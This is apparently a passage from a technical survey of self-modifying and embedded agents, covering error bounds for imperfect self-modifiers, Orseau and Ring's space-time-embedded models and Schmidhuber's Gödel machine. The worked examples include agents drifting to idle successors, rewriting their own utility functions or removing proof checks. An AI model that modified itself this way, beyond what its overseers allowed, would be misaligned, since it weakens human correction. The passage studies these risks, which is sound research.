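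One possible remedy is to put the initial policy back in charge. Tětek and colleagues show that this loses at most $\epsilon$ at any history where the initial policy is $\epsilon$-optimal, and it can gain far more. Restoring program 1 at step 45 would raise the robot's expected total from about 9.02 to 9.99. Program 1 would then name program 2 again, so an operator would have to keep restoring program 1, and the model doesn't include one. Tětek and colleagues deliberately leave out human correction, and they see their result as a further reason to research it.

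Whether this matters depends on why the agent discounts the future. If its owner really cares only a tenth as much about something 22 steps away, the total loss is less than 0.01, which is negligible. But designers may discount only because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, which Tětek and colleagues think is more likely. In that case, the owner cares about step 67 as much as step 1, but the robot has stopped working by then.

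The permitted loss grows faster with heavier discounting. With $\gamma = 0.5$ it doubles at every step and passes 1 after seven steps, compared with 459 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$.

The theorem describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will do this badly. A chain of 66 diligent programs followed by an idle one looks artificial, but an agent with this tolerance has no reason to prefer a chain that goes on working, because everything after step 66 is worth less to it than the error it allows itself. It would behave well in the distant future only by luck, or because programs that work now tend to keep working.

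Hibbard's rule keeps the present policy unless a change brings a strict gain. If the robot applied it without error, the rule would block the chain, since program 1 gains nothing by naming program 2. But an agent that misjudges values by 0.01 may see a gain where there is none. Knowing about its own errors might not help much, since Tětek and colleagues point out that in their model any reasoning about the errors is subject to the same errors. They leave open whether an agent that understood its limits more reliably would be more reluctant to modify itself.

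### Errors that stay the same size

Tětek and colleagues consider three other imperfections, all in what the agent knows. Its utility function may be off by up to $\epsilon$ at each step. The probability its belief assigns to any set of next percepts may be off by up to $\epsilon$. Or it may discount too steeply, using $\gamma$ when the correct factor is $\gamma^*$. In each case the agent still plans perfectly with the knowledge it has.

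These errors cause losses, but the bound on the loss is the same at every step, because Theorem 16 still applies to a perfect planner with faulty knowledge.

| Imperfection | Bound on the loss | With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choices | $\min\big(\epsilon/\gamma^{t-1},\, 1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | 0.01 at first, 10 from step 67 |
| Inaccurate utility | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 0.2 |
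| Inaccurate belief | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/\big(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)\big)$ | about 1.65 |

The last two rows have a factor of 2 because the agent can overrate its own choice and underrate the best one at the same time. Suppose working is really worth 1 per step and tidying 0.98, and the agent scores both at 0.99. Each score is off by 0.01, but the agent may tidy forever and lose 0.02 per step, or 0.2 in total.

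A wrong belief does more harm because its effects can accumulate within a single plan. In the example Tětek and colleagues use, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step until an action fails, and nothing afterwards. One action never fails and another fails 2 per cent of the time, but the agent thinks both fail 1 per cent of the time. It therefore has no reason to avoid the risky action, and sooner or later it loses all future reward.

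Impatience can cause a larger loss than either. Suppose an agent must choose between 1 point at each of the first seven steps and 1 point at every step from the eighth onwards. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the early points are worth 5.2 and the late ones 4.8, so the agent takes the early ones. If the correct factor is 0.99, the early points are worth 6.8 and the late ones 93.2. The agent therefore loses 86 of the 100 points that a perfect score is worth. The theorem allows a loss of at most about 87 for these two factors.

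An error that doesn't grow can still be large. At the first step, all three kinds of faulty knowledge can cause a far greater loss than a tolerance of 0.01. Tětek and colleagues show that self-modification doesn't add to this loss. If an agent has several imperfections, the bounds add up, and only the term for suboptimal choices grows with time.

The evidence for the knowledge errors is also stronger because it covers random errors as well as the worst case. If the errors in the utility function are random, the average loss in a simple example is $\epsilon/\big(2(1-\gamma)\big)$, or 0.05 with the same numbers, a quarter of the worst case. Random errors in the belief also produce losses within a constant factor of the bound. Tětek and colleagues have no such result for suboptimal choices, so their work doesn't show how fast a typical imperfect agent would deteriorate. They propose a full probabilistic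 analysis as future work.

### Answers that always arrive on time

Real programs make suboptimal choices largely because they run out of time. In Tětek and colleagues' model, $\epsilon$ represents this limit, but nothing determines how large it is or how much computing time it would take to reduce it. The agent can't compute for another second to reduce its error from 0.01 to 0.005, or decide that the second would be better used elsewhere. Orseau and Ring instead study agents that no computer could run, because only those can guarantee an optimal strategy.

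Suppose the driver in the desert will wait for one minute. The agent can install program A, which considers every possible way of paying and takes an hour to answer the driver's questions, or program B, which follows a rule of thumb, answers in a second and does 0.01 worse. In reality, the driver would leave before A answered, so only B would get the ride. In both models, however, each program acts before the next step begins, so A is the better successor by 0.01.

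If the environment can read the code, we could try to fix this by having the agent believe that naming A lowers the probability of a ride. But then somebody has to supply the right penalty for every program, and no algorithm can determine in general how long a program will run just by reading it. A would be late in the model itself only if the world that contains the driver also ran A.

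## What does it mean for the environment to compute the agent?

A robot's program runs on a chip in the same room as the robot. The room can overheat the chip, a visitor can unplug it, and the room keeps changing while the chip calculates. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring work towards a model with these features by first limiting the agent's time and memory, then letting the environment rewrite the agent's program, and finally letting the environment run the program as well.

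### A fixed budget for every step

The model builds on two older ideas. Shane Legg's measure of intelligence scores a program by the same weighted average reward that AIXI maximises, regardless of how much computing the program needs. Stuart Russell's bounded optimality selects the best program that a particular machine can run. If the program has no action ready at the end of a time step, the machine takes a default action.

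Orseau and Ring combine the two and add the choice of a successor. Let $\Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}$ be the set of programs that run for at most $\tilde t$ computing steps per interaction and fit into $\tilde l$ bits, working memory included. At step $t$, program $\pi_t$ receives the latest percept and returns a world action $\check a_t$ together with its successor $\pi_{t+1}$, possibly at random. Its value after the world history $\check h_{<t}$ is

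$$V(\pi_t, \check h_{<t}) = \sum_{\check a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}} \pi_t(\check a_t, \pi_{t+1} \mid e_{t-1}) \sum_{e_t} \rho(e_t \mid \check h_{<t}\,\check a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(\check h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, \check h_{1:t})\big].$$

The first sum averages over everything $\pi_t$ might return, and the second over the percepts that might follow. The number $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$, and the weights of all steps add up to 1. The utility function scores the history so far, and the last term is the value of continuing with $\pi_{t+1}$. The best agent is the program with the highest value at the start:

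$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde t,\tilde l}} V(\pi_1, \epsilon).$$

Like the realistic value function, this one keeps a single utility function and follows the successor that actually takes over. It also keeps modification-independence, since neither $\rho$ nor $u$ depends on the sequence of programs. But self-modification is no longer redundant, because a program receives only the latest percept and not the whole history. The corridor robot's program Z can't work here, because it looks up its last command in the history. Programs A and B still work, because the program that is running shows which way the robot last turned. In general, an agent in this model remembers something by writing it into its successor.

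The time limit also changes the ranking of the two programs that the stranded agent in the desert might install, one that takes an hour to answer the driver and one that takes a second. If each step lasts a minute, the slow program misses its deadline, the agent gives the default response and the driver leaves. However, the agent has the same amount of computation per step throughout and can't increase it, for example by getting a faster chip. A program that answers in one second is also worth no more than one that gives the same answer in fifty-nine.

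There are only finitely many programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, so one of them must be best. But Orseau and Ring take $\rho$ to be a universal mixture over environments, much like AIXI's, so no algorithm can calculate the values exactly. The definition is therefore uncomputable, even though the program it picks out is an ordinary computable one.

### Proposing a successor

A space-embedded agent keeps its code and memory in the environment. In the 2011 paper on the Simpleton Gambit, the environment could read the agent's code, and now it can overwrite the code too. Program $\pi_t$ only proposes a successor, $\pi'_{t+1}$. The environment returns a sensor report $\check e_t$ and the actual successor $\pi_{t+1}$, which may be the proposed program, a damaged copy of it or something unrelated. With $a_t = (\check a_t, \pi'_{t+1})$ and $e_t = (\check e_t, \pi_{t+1})$, the value becomes

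$$V(\pi_t, h_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} \pi_t(a_t \mid \check e_{t-1}) \sum_{e_t} \rho(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(h_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, h_{1:t})\big].$$

The formula looks almost unchanged, but $\rho$ must now predict the agent's next program as well as its next sensor report. The history $h$ also contains the programs, so both the belief and the utility function can depend on them, and modification-independence no longer holds.

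This model can represent the technician, the virus and the damaged Mars rover that Everitt and colleagues' model left out. Suppose a vacuum cleaner collects 1 per step at the top of the stairs and 0.6 per step in the hallway. At each step by the stairs, it has a one-in-ten chance of a fall that replaces its program with R, which turns right forever and collects nothing. The step weights start at 0.1 and are multiplied by 0.9 after each step. A program that stays in the hallway is then worth 0.6, and one that stays by the stairs is worth $0.1/(1 - 0.9 \times 0.9) \approx 0.53$. If the designers assumed that the environment always returns the proposed successor, they would value the stairs at 1 and choose the wrong program. Orseau and Ring give this kind of mistake as a reason for the model, since an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that outside events can alter its computer.

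The split into commands, sensor reports and programs turns out to be unnecessary. The environment writes the next program anyway, so it can write the sensor report directly into the agent's memory, and it can read the agent's command from the same place. Let $\pi'_t$ now stand for everything the agent leaves in its memory at step $t$, and let $H_{1:t} = \pi_1\pi'_1 \dots \pi_t\pi'_t$ be the record of all memory contents. Then

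$$V(\pi_t, H_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi'_t} \pi_t(\pi'_t) \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid H_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(H_{1:t}\,\pi_{t+1}) + V(\pi_{t+1}, H_{1:t})\big].$$

The agent turns $\pi_t$ into $\pi'_t$ and the environment turns $\pi'_t$ into $\pi_{t+1}$, like two people who take turns to edit the same page.

The agent is still privileged in one way, because a separate machine with unlimited computing power calculates $\pi'_t$ and delivers it instantly, however much computation that takes. The agent's code may even be uncomputable, as AIXI's is.

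### What an environment can do to an agent it can edit

An environment that can change an agent's memory but not its code can keep any deterministic agent from ever earning a reward. Orseau and Ring give an example in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*. At each step, the agent presses one of two buttons. After each of the first two steps, the environment gives no reward and resets the agent's memory to the same short text. From the third step on, it gives a reward of 1 if the agent presses a different button from the one it pressed at step 2. Otherwise it gives no reward and resets the memory to that text again.

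A deterministic agent with the same memory always presses the same button, so it never earns anything. An agent that tosses a coin earns 1 at half of the steps, so it does better than any deterministic agent, however intelligent. Orseau and Ring give the random agent's average as one divided by the number of actions, which is right for two buttons but too low for more. With four buttons, for example, three earn 1, so the average is 3/4 rather than 1/4. In AIXI's ordinary setting, by contrast, some deterministic agent is always among the best.

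Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, considers it more realistic for the agent to have a small secure memory and a large vulnerable one. The agent could keep cryptographic keys in the secure memory and use them to detect changes to the rest, but this wouldn't restore what it has forgotten.

If the environment also contains the agent's code, rewards can depend on which program the agent is running. For every program $\pi$, Orseau and Ring define an environment that gives $\pi$ a reward of 0 at every step and gives any other agent a reward of 1. Every reward-driven agent therefore does worse in the long run than some other agent in at least one environment. This environment could not exist in the standard model, because there two programs that take the same actions receive the same rewards.

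The argument rules out a program that is best in every environment, but not one with the highest average. Each of these environments penalizes only one program, and a programmer who knew about it could avoid the penalty by changing an irrelevant bit. How much these environments lower the program's average depends on $\rho$. An environment that singles out $\pi$ has to contain a description of $\pi$, so a prior that halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description gives this one very little weight if $\pi$ has no short description.

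### No separate machine

The last change takes away the agent's private computer. In the space-embedded formula, $\pi_t(\pi'_t)$ is the probability that the agent's program, run elsewhere, produces $\pi'_t$. Orseau and Ring replace it with $\rho'(\pi'_t \mid H_{<t}\,\pi_t)$, the probability that the environment produces $\pi'_t$ when it runs $\pi_t$. Both edits to the page now come from the same source, so there's no reason to keep them apart. If we merge the two into a single step from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_{t+1}$, we get the value of a space-time-embedded agent:

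$$V(\pi_{1:t}) = \sum_{\pi_{t+1}} \rho(\pi_{t+1} \mid \pi_{1:t})\,\big[\gamma_{t+1}\, u(\pi_{1:t+1}) + V(\pi_{1:t+1})\big],$$

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1).$$

The history no longer includes actions and percepts, and is just a sequence of the agent's states. The model also no longer has the time limit $\tilde t$, because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. The same world computes both the driver in the desert and the slow program, so the driver leaves because the program is still running when the driver's minute is up.

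The length limit $\tilde l$ still applies, but only to the first program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long when nothing is known about the environment. Orseau and Ring interpret $\tilde l$ as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. After the first step, the agent can grow to whatever size the environment allows.

*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives a puzzle that shows what changes when the environment computes the agent. A box holds ten prizes. An agent can take one, or it can do a huge calculation to crack the box and take all ten. But the box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. A space-embedded agent calculates on a separate machine, so the calculation doesn't heat anything in the environment and cracking the box is worth 10. If the environment runs the agent's program, the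 calculation heats the chip and the agent gets 0, while a program that takes one prize without much thought gets 1. A third program might first move its chip somewhere cold. Orseau and Ring see it as an advantage of their model that an agent's actions can improve the device it runs on.

They suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes. This one has several tapes, and one of them starts with the agent's program on it. The machine uses that tape like any other working memory, so the tape is part of the environment's internal state. The machine has no second processor for the agent and no special channel for messages, and its reading and writing heads needn't move in step. Whether the symbols on the agent's tape amount to a program depends on the rest of the machine, which might follow them as instructions,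 overwrite them or never read them.

### One maximisation, before anything happens

AIXI's formula contains a maximum at every future step. The recursion for a space-time-embedded agent contains none. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, unrolls it into a single expected sum, which in the present notation is

$$V(\pi_1) = \mathbb{E}_\rho\big[\,\gamma_2\, u(\pi_{1:2}) + \gamma_3\, u(\pi_{1:3}) + \gamma_4\, u(\pi_{1:4}) + \dots \;\big|\; \pi_1\,\big].$$

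The only maximisation in the equation is the search for $\pi_1$. The resource-bounded and space-embedded agents also come from a single search for the best first program, but their formulas contain a separate factor for what $\pi_t$ does. Here that factor is part of $\rho$. The program may contain a routine that compares options and picks the best one, but $\rho$ predicts the routine's output in the same way as any other event.

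Orseau and Ring accept this consequence. They hold that only the processes that define the first program, such as its programmers, exercise genuine choice. But they add that the programmers are also part of the environment, so the agent is ultimately a product of the environment's initial conditions. Taken literally, this means the programmers have no genuine choice either. The maximisation is then best understood as a standard for judging a first program, whether or not anyone ever performs it.

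Everitt and colleagues' safety theorem addresses whether a good planner would choose a bad successor. That question also changes, because the agent no longer chooses anything in the formula. The designer has to foresee all the successors and score them by a fixed utility function. The utility function and the step weights determine which program is best, but the program needn't contain either.

### A heart in the Game of Life

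Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either live or dead. Each cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its eight neighbours. The first program fills a square of cells, which measures 100 by 100 if $\tilde l$ is 10,000 bits. The designer chooses which cells in the square start live, while the cells outside can be in any state. A particular pattern in the square is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may come in from outside and destroy it.

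Suppose the steps after the start have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the designer has two candidates. One builds a wall that protects the heart for exactly three steps. Its value is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 = 0.875.$$

The other tries to dodge. With probability 0.6 it keeps the heart intact forever, and otherwise the heart lasts two steps:

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times \big(\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\big) = 0.9.$$

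The designer should choose the program that dodges. The Game of Life is deterministic, so the 0.6 reflects the designer's uncertainty about the cells outside the square. The designer assigns 60 per cent probability to surroundings in which dodging works. If that probability fell below one half, the wall would be better.

The ranking also depends on how quickly the weights shrink.

| First program | Weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Weights 2/3, 2/9, 2/27, … |
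|---|---|---|
| Wall: three steps for certain | 0.875 | 0.963 |
| Dodge: forever with probability 0.6, otherwise two steps | 0.900 | 0.956 |

Orseau and Ring describe the best program as the one that maximises the expected number of steps the heart survives, but their equation doesn't compute exactly that. If it simply counted steps, any chance of surviving forever would beat a guarantee of any finite number of steps, so the program that dodges would win even with a one-in-a-million chance of success.

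Neither program needs to contain any information about its heart or about the counting. The agent may also move out of its original square, or mix with its surroundings until nobody can tell which cells belong to it. Orseau and Ring therefore warn that the notation $\pi_t$ may be misleading after the first interaction. It's better to read it as the part of the world that the utility function evaluates. That part can be the entire grid, for example if the designer wants as many live cells as possible, wherever they are.

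### Self-reference, seen from outside

An agent inside its world changes that world by thinking about it. A program that tries to predict the temperature of the computer it runs on heats that computer, so a complete prediction would have to include the heat produced by making it. Self-reference arises even more directly when an agent must prove things about its own successors.

Orseau and Ring avoid the problem by computing the value of each possible first program within the limits the environment sets, then selecting the program with the highest value. In the ten-prize puzzle, one program might model its own heat in detail, another might follow a rule of thumb such as "never calculate for long", and a third might ignore heat altogether. The designer only has to compare how many prizes each ends up with. The best program handles self-reference only to the extent that doing so is worthwhile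 in its environment, which may be not at all.

This works as a definition because the scoring takes place outside the world. It's less helpful to a designer who lives in the same world as the agent and whose calculations take time and energy there. Soares shows that a predictor with limited computing power can, like AIXI, be unable to consider the world that runs it. A predictor that considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps between turns needs more than $t$ steps per turn to compare them, so it gives its own world a probability of zero.

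### Too few assumptions?

Hibbard calls the framework elegant and sees its strength in how little it assumes. It can express any way of embedding an agent in an environment and any way in which the agent might change. But he objects that it gives no method for working out $\rho$. A standard agent can estimate $\rho$ from its past actions and observations, but the final equation contains neither, so there is nothing in it from which to estimate $\rho$. Orseau and Ring admit that they have little insight into $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in.

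Orseau and Ring suggest starting from a universal prior and adjusting it for whatever we already know. Leuenberger tries this for human agents. He treats each $\pi_t$ as a state of the whole brain, weights every sequence of such states by the lengths of the programs that output it, and then updates on the person's present state. This defines $\rho$, but nobody can compute it, and Leuenberger concedes that almost all of the programs in the mixture output strings that have nothing to do with minds. Hibbard's objection therefore still applies for anyone who wants to build an agent. He proposes instead that an agent learn a model of itself. It calculates how well things went after each moment in its history and learns to predict such values for new actions. This gives usable numbers, but it brings back the actions and observations that Orseau and Ring had removed.

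Soares similarly objects that the framework describes the problem human programmers face when they write an embedded agent, and requires them to supply a $\rho$ that already sums up their beliefs about the world. It therefore explains little about how an agent inside the world could arrive at such beliefs.

Wyeth and Hutter, who study a less radical variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, agree that the space-time-embedded model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence. The Game of Life gives some support to this doubt. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes if the cells around it are dead. If the heart is such a block, and $\rho$ puts nearly all its weight on empty surroundings, then a square containing only the block does about as well as any program can,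 even though it perceives and computes nothing. Orseau and Ring expect the best program to behave in sophisticated ways when survival requires it and $\tilde l$ is large enough. But whether survival requires intelligence then depends on $\rho$, which the model leaves open.

Orseau replies to such worries in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He agrees that the framework covers stones as well as agents, but points out that the usual framework does too, since a stone is an agent that ignores its input and always outputs the same thing. He also thinks the loss of a clear boundary is realistic, because an artificial intelligence could copy itself or spread over many computers, making it hard to identify as a single thing. To the complaint that the framework is too hard to use, he answers that the difficulty comes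 from the real world.

This is a good defence of the model as a description, but the critics wanted something a designer could use, and even an accurate description can fail to provide that. Orseau's comments in the interview suggest when the extra realism is worth having. He says the usual framework is fairly safe to use as long as nothing can break or alter the agent's brain. That condition is hard to meet for software, since source code is easier to tamper with than a human brain, and Orseau expects advanced systems to face a huge number of tampering attempts. He and Ring also concede in their paper that for narrow applications the model may be a step backwards from Russell's, because it hides the loop of actions and observations that makes an agent's behaviour easy to reason about.

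### Reasoning, boundaries and the search for a program

The final equation ranks first programs without describing how any of them works. A program with a high value might plan ahead, follow a list of fixed responses or sit still behind a wall. *Embedded Agency* asks how an agent should reason when its model of the world has to fit inside that world. Orseau and Ring's best program presumably reasons well under this constraint if its environment requires it, but the equation doesn't show how.

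The model doesn't determine the agent's boundary either. Orseau and Ring ask whether the first program, the utility function or the step weights determine an agent's identity, and what it means for an agent to live or die. They leave these questions unanswered, but consider being able to state them formally to be progress.

*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) recovers a boundary between agent and environment by adding assumptions. Its environments resemble the Game of Life: they can simulate any algorithm, and each cell depends only on cells nearby. An agent consists of a finite set of internal cells, with further cells for input and output. If the input cells are exactly those that can influence the internal ones over a given number of steps, the agent is equivalent to a policy with a memory that acts on an environment it can only partly observe. This restores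 the familiar loop of actions and percepts, even though the environment computes the agent. However, the internal cells stay in one place, so this definition cannot follow a pattern that moves across the grid, such as a drifting heart.

Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a goal for such an agent, because they find that Orseau and Ring did not consider learning under limited capacity. The agent should keep its future behaviour complex but predictable from its past. For an approximate version of this goal, they prove that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. The result depends on the goal, and someone who wanted a robot to vacuum a floor would choose a different one.

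Finally, the equation gives no procedure for finding $\pi^*$. There are about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ programs of at most 100 bits, and a useful robot would need a far longer program. Even a designer who could list them all would need $\rho$ to score them. Testing them one by one in the real world wouldn't replace that calculation, because each program changes the world in which the next one starts.

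## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

A Gödel machine can start with a mediocre program instead of the best initial program, which Orseau and Ring's equation defines. While that program runs, the machine searches for a proof that some rewrite of its own code would raise its expected utility, and it makes the change if it finds one. Schmidhuber set out the design in *Gödel Machines* (2003) and revised it over the next three years. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, who proved his theorems of 1931 with formulas that refer to themselves.

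### The machine and its axioms

The machine is a computer that runs for $T$ clock cycles. Everything it stores at cycle $t$ forms a string of bits, $s(t)$. This string contains the program $p$, the clock, the latest input $x$ from the environment and the latest output $y$. One cycle is one elementary operation, so millions of cycles may pass between two inputs.

The initial program has two parts that share the processor. The solver deals with the environment, and any reinforcement learning algorithm will do, such as the vacuum cleaner's Q-learning. The proof searcher looks for rewrites. Both serve a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life:

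$$u(s, \mathit{Env}) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\, \sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, \mathit{Env} \,\Big]$$

Here $\mathit{Env}$ is the state of the environment, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution. The machine may know only that $\mu$ belongs to some set of distributions. There is no discount factor. The sum runs over clock cycles, so a slow program usually collects less reward before time runs out. Designers can choose another utility function, for example one that scores the worst case instead of the average.

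To prove anything about its own future, the machine needs axioms, which its designers write into the initial program.

| Axioms about | Example for a vacuum cleaner |
|---|---|
| Hardware | The instruction pointer goes up by 1 each cycle unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | Each clean square metre adds 1 to the total reward |
| Environment | Dirt appears according to one of a given set of distributions |
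| Probability, arithmetic and strings | The standard textbook axioms |
| Initial state | Bits 7 to 9 of the first state were 010 |
| Utility | Utility is the expected sum of rewards until cycle $T$ |

The axioms about the initial state let the machine reason about its own code, including the proof searcher. A program can print its own text, so this isn't circular.

### From proof technique to rewrite

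The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which write proofs. A technique can read any part of the machine's memory and do ordinary arithmetic in a scratch area. It can change the current proof only through six special instructions.

Three of these instructions handle the logic. *Get-axiom* adds an axiom to the proof. *Apply-rule* applies an inference rule to two theorems already in the proof, and stops the proof technique if the rule doesn't apply to them. *Delete-theorem* deletes a theorem to free memory. No instruction can add an invalid step, so the machine doesn't have to check finished proofs separately.

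*State2theorem* reads part of the machine's memory and records the contents as a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at cycle 7,775,555". This lets the machine use sensor data. It can also run a program and record the result, which is sometimes quicker than deducing it. But reading can change the bits being read, for instance when they include the reading routine's own counter. The instruction first checks for this and does nothing if the bits might change.

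*Set-switchprog* copies part of the scratch area into a variable called *switchprog*. The copied code is the candidate rewrite, a program that will alter $p$ if it runs. A successful technique must therefore both write a candidate and prove that running it is worthwhile.

The last instruction, *check*, examines the newest theorem in the proof. If the theorem states that running *switchprog* at some cycle $t_1$ is better than not running it, and there is still time to act before $t_1$, *check* changes the *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until after $t_1$ and transfers control to *switchprog*. Nothing else can set the bit or start *switchprog*. *Switchprog* may overwrite the solver, the searcher and even the axioms, but not parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

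### What the target theorem compares

The statement that *check* looks for is the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit} = 1),\, \mathit{Env}(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\mathit{switchbit} = 0),\, \mathit{Env}(t_1)\big]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "the same state, except that the bit has this value". On the left, *switchprog* takes over at $t_1$, while on the right the present program continues, including its search. So the machine compares the rewrite with everything it might still achieve if it doesn't switch at $t_1$, including through better rewrites it would find later.

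Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a million cycles left and gets a reward of 1 for each square metre it cleans. It needs 200 cycles per square metre, half of which go to the searcher. The searcher has found rewrite A, a faster route-planning subroutine that reduces this to 160 cycles. Installing A takes 40,000 cycles, during which the robot neither cleans nor searches.

If the robot never found another rewrite, it would clean 5,000 square metres without A and $960{,}000/160 = 6{,}000$ with A. But suppose another 200,000 cycles of search would lead to rewrite B, which reduces the time to 100 cycles per square metre and also takes 40,000 cycles to install. Without A, the robot cleans 1,000 square metres before it finds B and 7,600 after installing it, for a total of 8,600. With A, it cleans 1,250 before it finds B but only 7,200 after installing it, because installing A used 40,000 cycles,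 so the total is 8,450.

| Choice now | No later rewrite | B after 200,000 cycles of search |
|---|---|---|
| Keep searching | 5,000 | 8,600 |
| Install A, which takes 40,000 cycles | 6,000 | 8,450 |
| Install A, which takes 10,000 cycles | 6,187 | 8,750 |

If B is coming, A is worth installing only if the installation takes fewer than 25,000 cycles. A saves enough time to clean 250 extra square metres before B arrives, and each 100 cycles of delay reduces the area cleaned at B's speed by one square metre.

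The machine can't use this table, because it hasn't found B. It has to prove that A is better than waiting, whatever the search would find. Suppose the axioms imply that no program can clean faster than one square metre per 100 cycles, because the wheels are too slow. Then a delay of 10,000 cycles loses at most 100 square metres of cleaning, which A makes up in 80,000 cycles. The machine still has to prove that the search wouldn't find a rewrite like B within those 80,000 cycles. An obvious way is to work through the next 80,000 cycles of the search, which takes about as long as running it.

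Schmidhuber suggests that the machine could easily prove the value of other rewrites, such as doubling the speed of one of the searcher's own subroutines, if the change takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime. It only has to show that switching has higher expected utility than not switching, without calculating either value. A faster searcher also finds later rewrites sooner, so the switch delays them less or not at all.

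Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem with $\geq$ in place of $>$. Under this version, the machine makes any change it can prove won't make things worse. Like the agents of Everitt and colleagues, it may then change itself for no gain.

### Globally optimal, relative to what?

Schmidhuber's main result, the Global Optimality Theorem, assumes that the axioms are consistent. It states that if the machine rewrites itself after proving a target theorem, running the program that performs the rewrite, called *switchprog*, has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another one.

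The proof is short. The alternative to switching is to keep searching, and the value of doing so includes the value of every *switchprog* the search might find later. If waiting for one of them were better, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not prove it. In the example, the search will soon find B, so even before then the machine can't prove that it should install the 40,000-cycle version of A. The procedure is therefore not greedy, meaning that it doesn't accept just any improvement over the present program.

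However, consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world, so consistency alone doesn't ensure that false statements are unprovable. If an axiom states that the wheels never slip, the machine may correctly deduce that a faster driving routine is better and then skid into a wall. The theorem guarantees good rewrites only if the axioms are true, or at least true enough not to prove a false target theorem.

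"Globally optimal" also means only that making the rewrite is better than waiting for this particular searcher to find an alternative. If some program C would clean 9,500 square metres but the searcher would need two million cycles to find it, the machine may install A, and the theorem still holds even though C is far better. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. If the machine never proves a target theorem, it runs its mediocre first program to the end.

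Schmidhuber notes that a Gödel machine can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the replacement is better according to the current one. This stops the chess program from adopting a utility function that always returns 1 if it would then play worse. It doesn't help designers who wrote the wrong initial utility function.

A rewrite could also remove the requirement for proofs and so allow harmful changes later. Schmidhuber replies that the target theorem covers this case, because the utility of switching includes the effects of all later rewrites. No separate level of the machine has to approve changes to the approval procedure. He is right about what the theorem covers, but including later rewrites makes it harder to prove. The machine may have to trust proofs that its successor hasn't found yet, and there are serious logical obstacles to such trust.

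### The cost of finding a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches through proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of listing all possible proofs in order of length. The time needed to list proofs grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but a short program can write a long proof. For example, a loop of a few instructions might produce a proof with a million similar steps.

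Each technique $w$ gets a share of the time that depends on its length. If the language has $K$ instructions and $w$ consists of $\ell$ of them, its share is $P(w) = K^{-\ell}$. In phase $i$ of the search, the searcher runs every technique whose share is at least $2^{-i}$ for up to $2^i P(w)$ steps, clearing the scratch area after each one. A technique with a share of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two in phase 4, four in phase 5 and so on. If it needs ten steps, it finishes in phase 7, when it gets sixteen. All the techniques together use at most 254 steps in these seven phases, apart from the clearing.

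In general, the search takes time proportional to $f/P(w)$ to finish running a technique that needs $f$ steps. Schmidhuber calls the search asymptotically optimal because the factor $1/P(w)$ stays the same as problems get harder and $f$ grows, and computer scientists usually ignore constant factors. This factor can be enormous. With 20 instructions in the language, $P(w)$ is about one in ten trillion for a technique of ten instructions. If the technique needs 1,000 steps, the search takes around $10^{16}$ steps, or about four months at a billion steps per second. A technique of twelve instructions that needs the same number of steps would take more than a century.

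Schmidhuber estimates that Hutter's related methods, which include AIXItl, suffer constant slowdowns of far more than $10^{1000}$ and can never remove them, because their proof searchers can't change. A Gödel machine can rewrite its searcher, and its utility function, unlike the usual measures of efficiency, rewards reducing constant factors. But the original searcher has to find the first improvement, so the machine faces the initial slowdown at least once. Schmidhuber suggests that designers add useful theorems as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to start from scratch, and he ends his paper by asking which ones they should choose.

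Schmidhuber also describes a proof searcher that saves the techniques that have worked before. It spends half its time on techniques that extend the most recent successful one, and the other half on techniques built from scratch. This helps if later proofs resemble earlier ones, but it doesn't help find the first proof.

Some first proofs are short. Suppose the solver is AIXItl, which prepares for a very long time before acting, and the axioms describe a world where pressing a lever brings the maximum reward. The machine can then prove that it should stop preparing and press the lever. At the other extreme, some utility functions and environments make every target theorem impossible to prove. Schmidhuber argues that we usually don't know in advance which kind of case we face, and that a Gödel machine can be used to find out.

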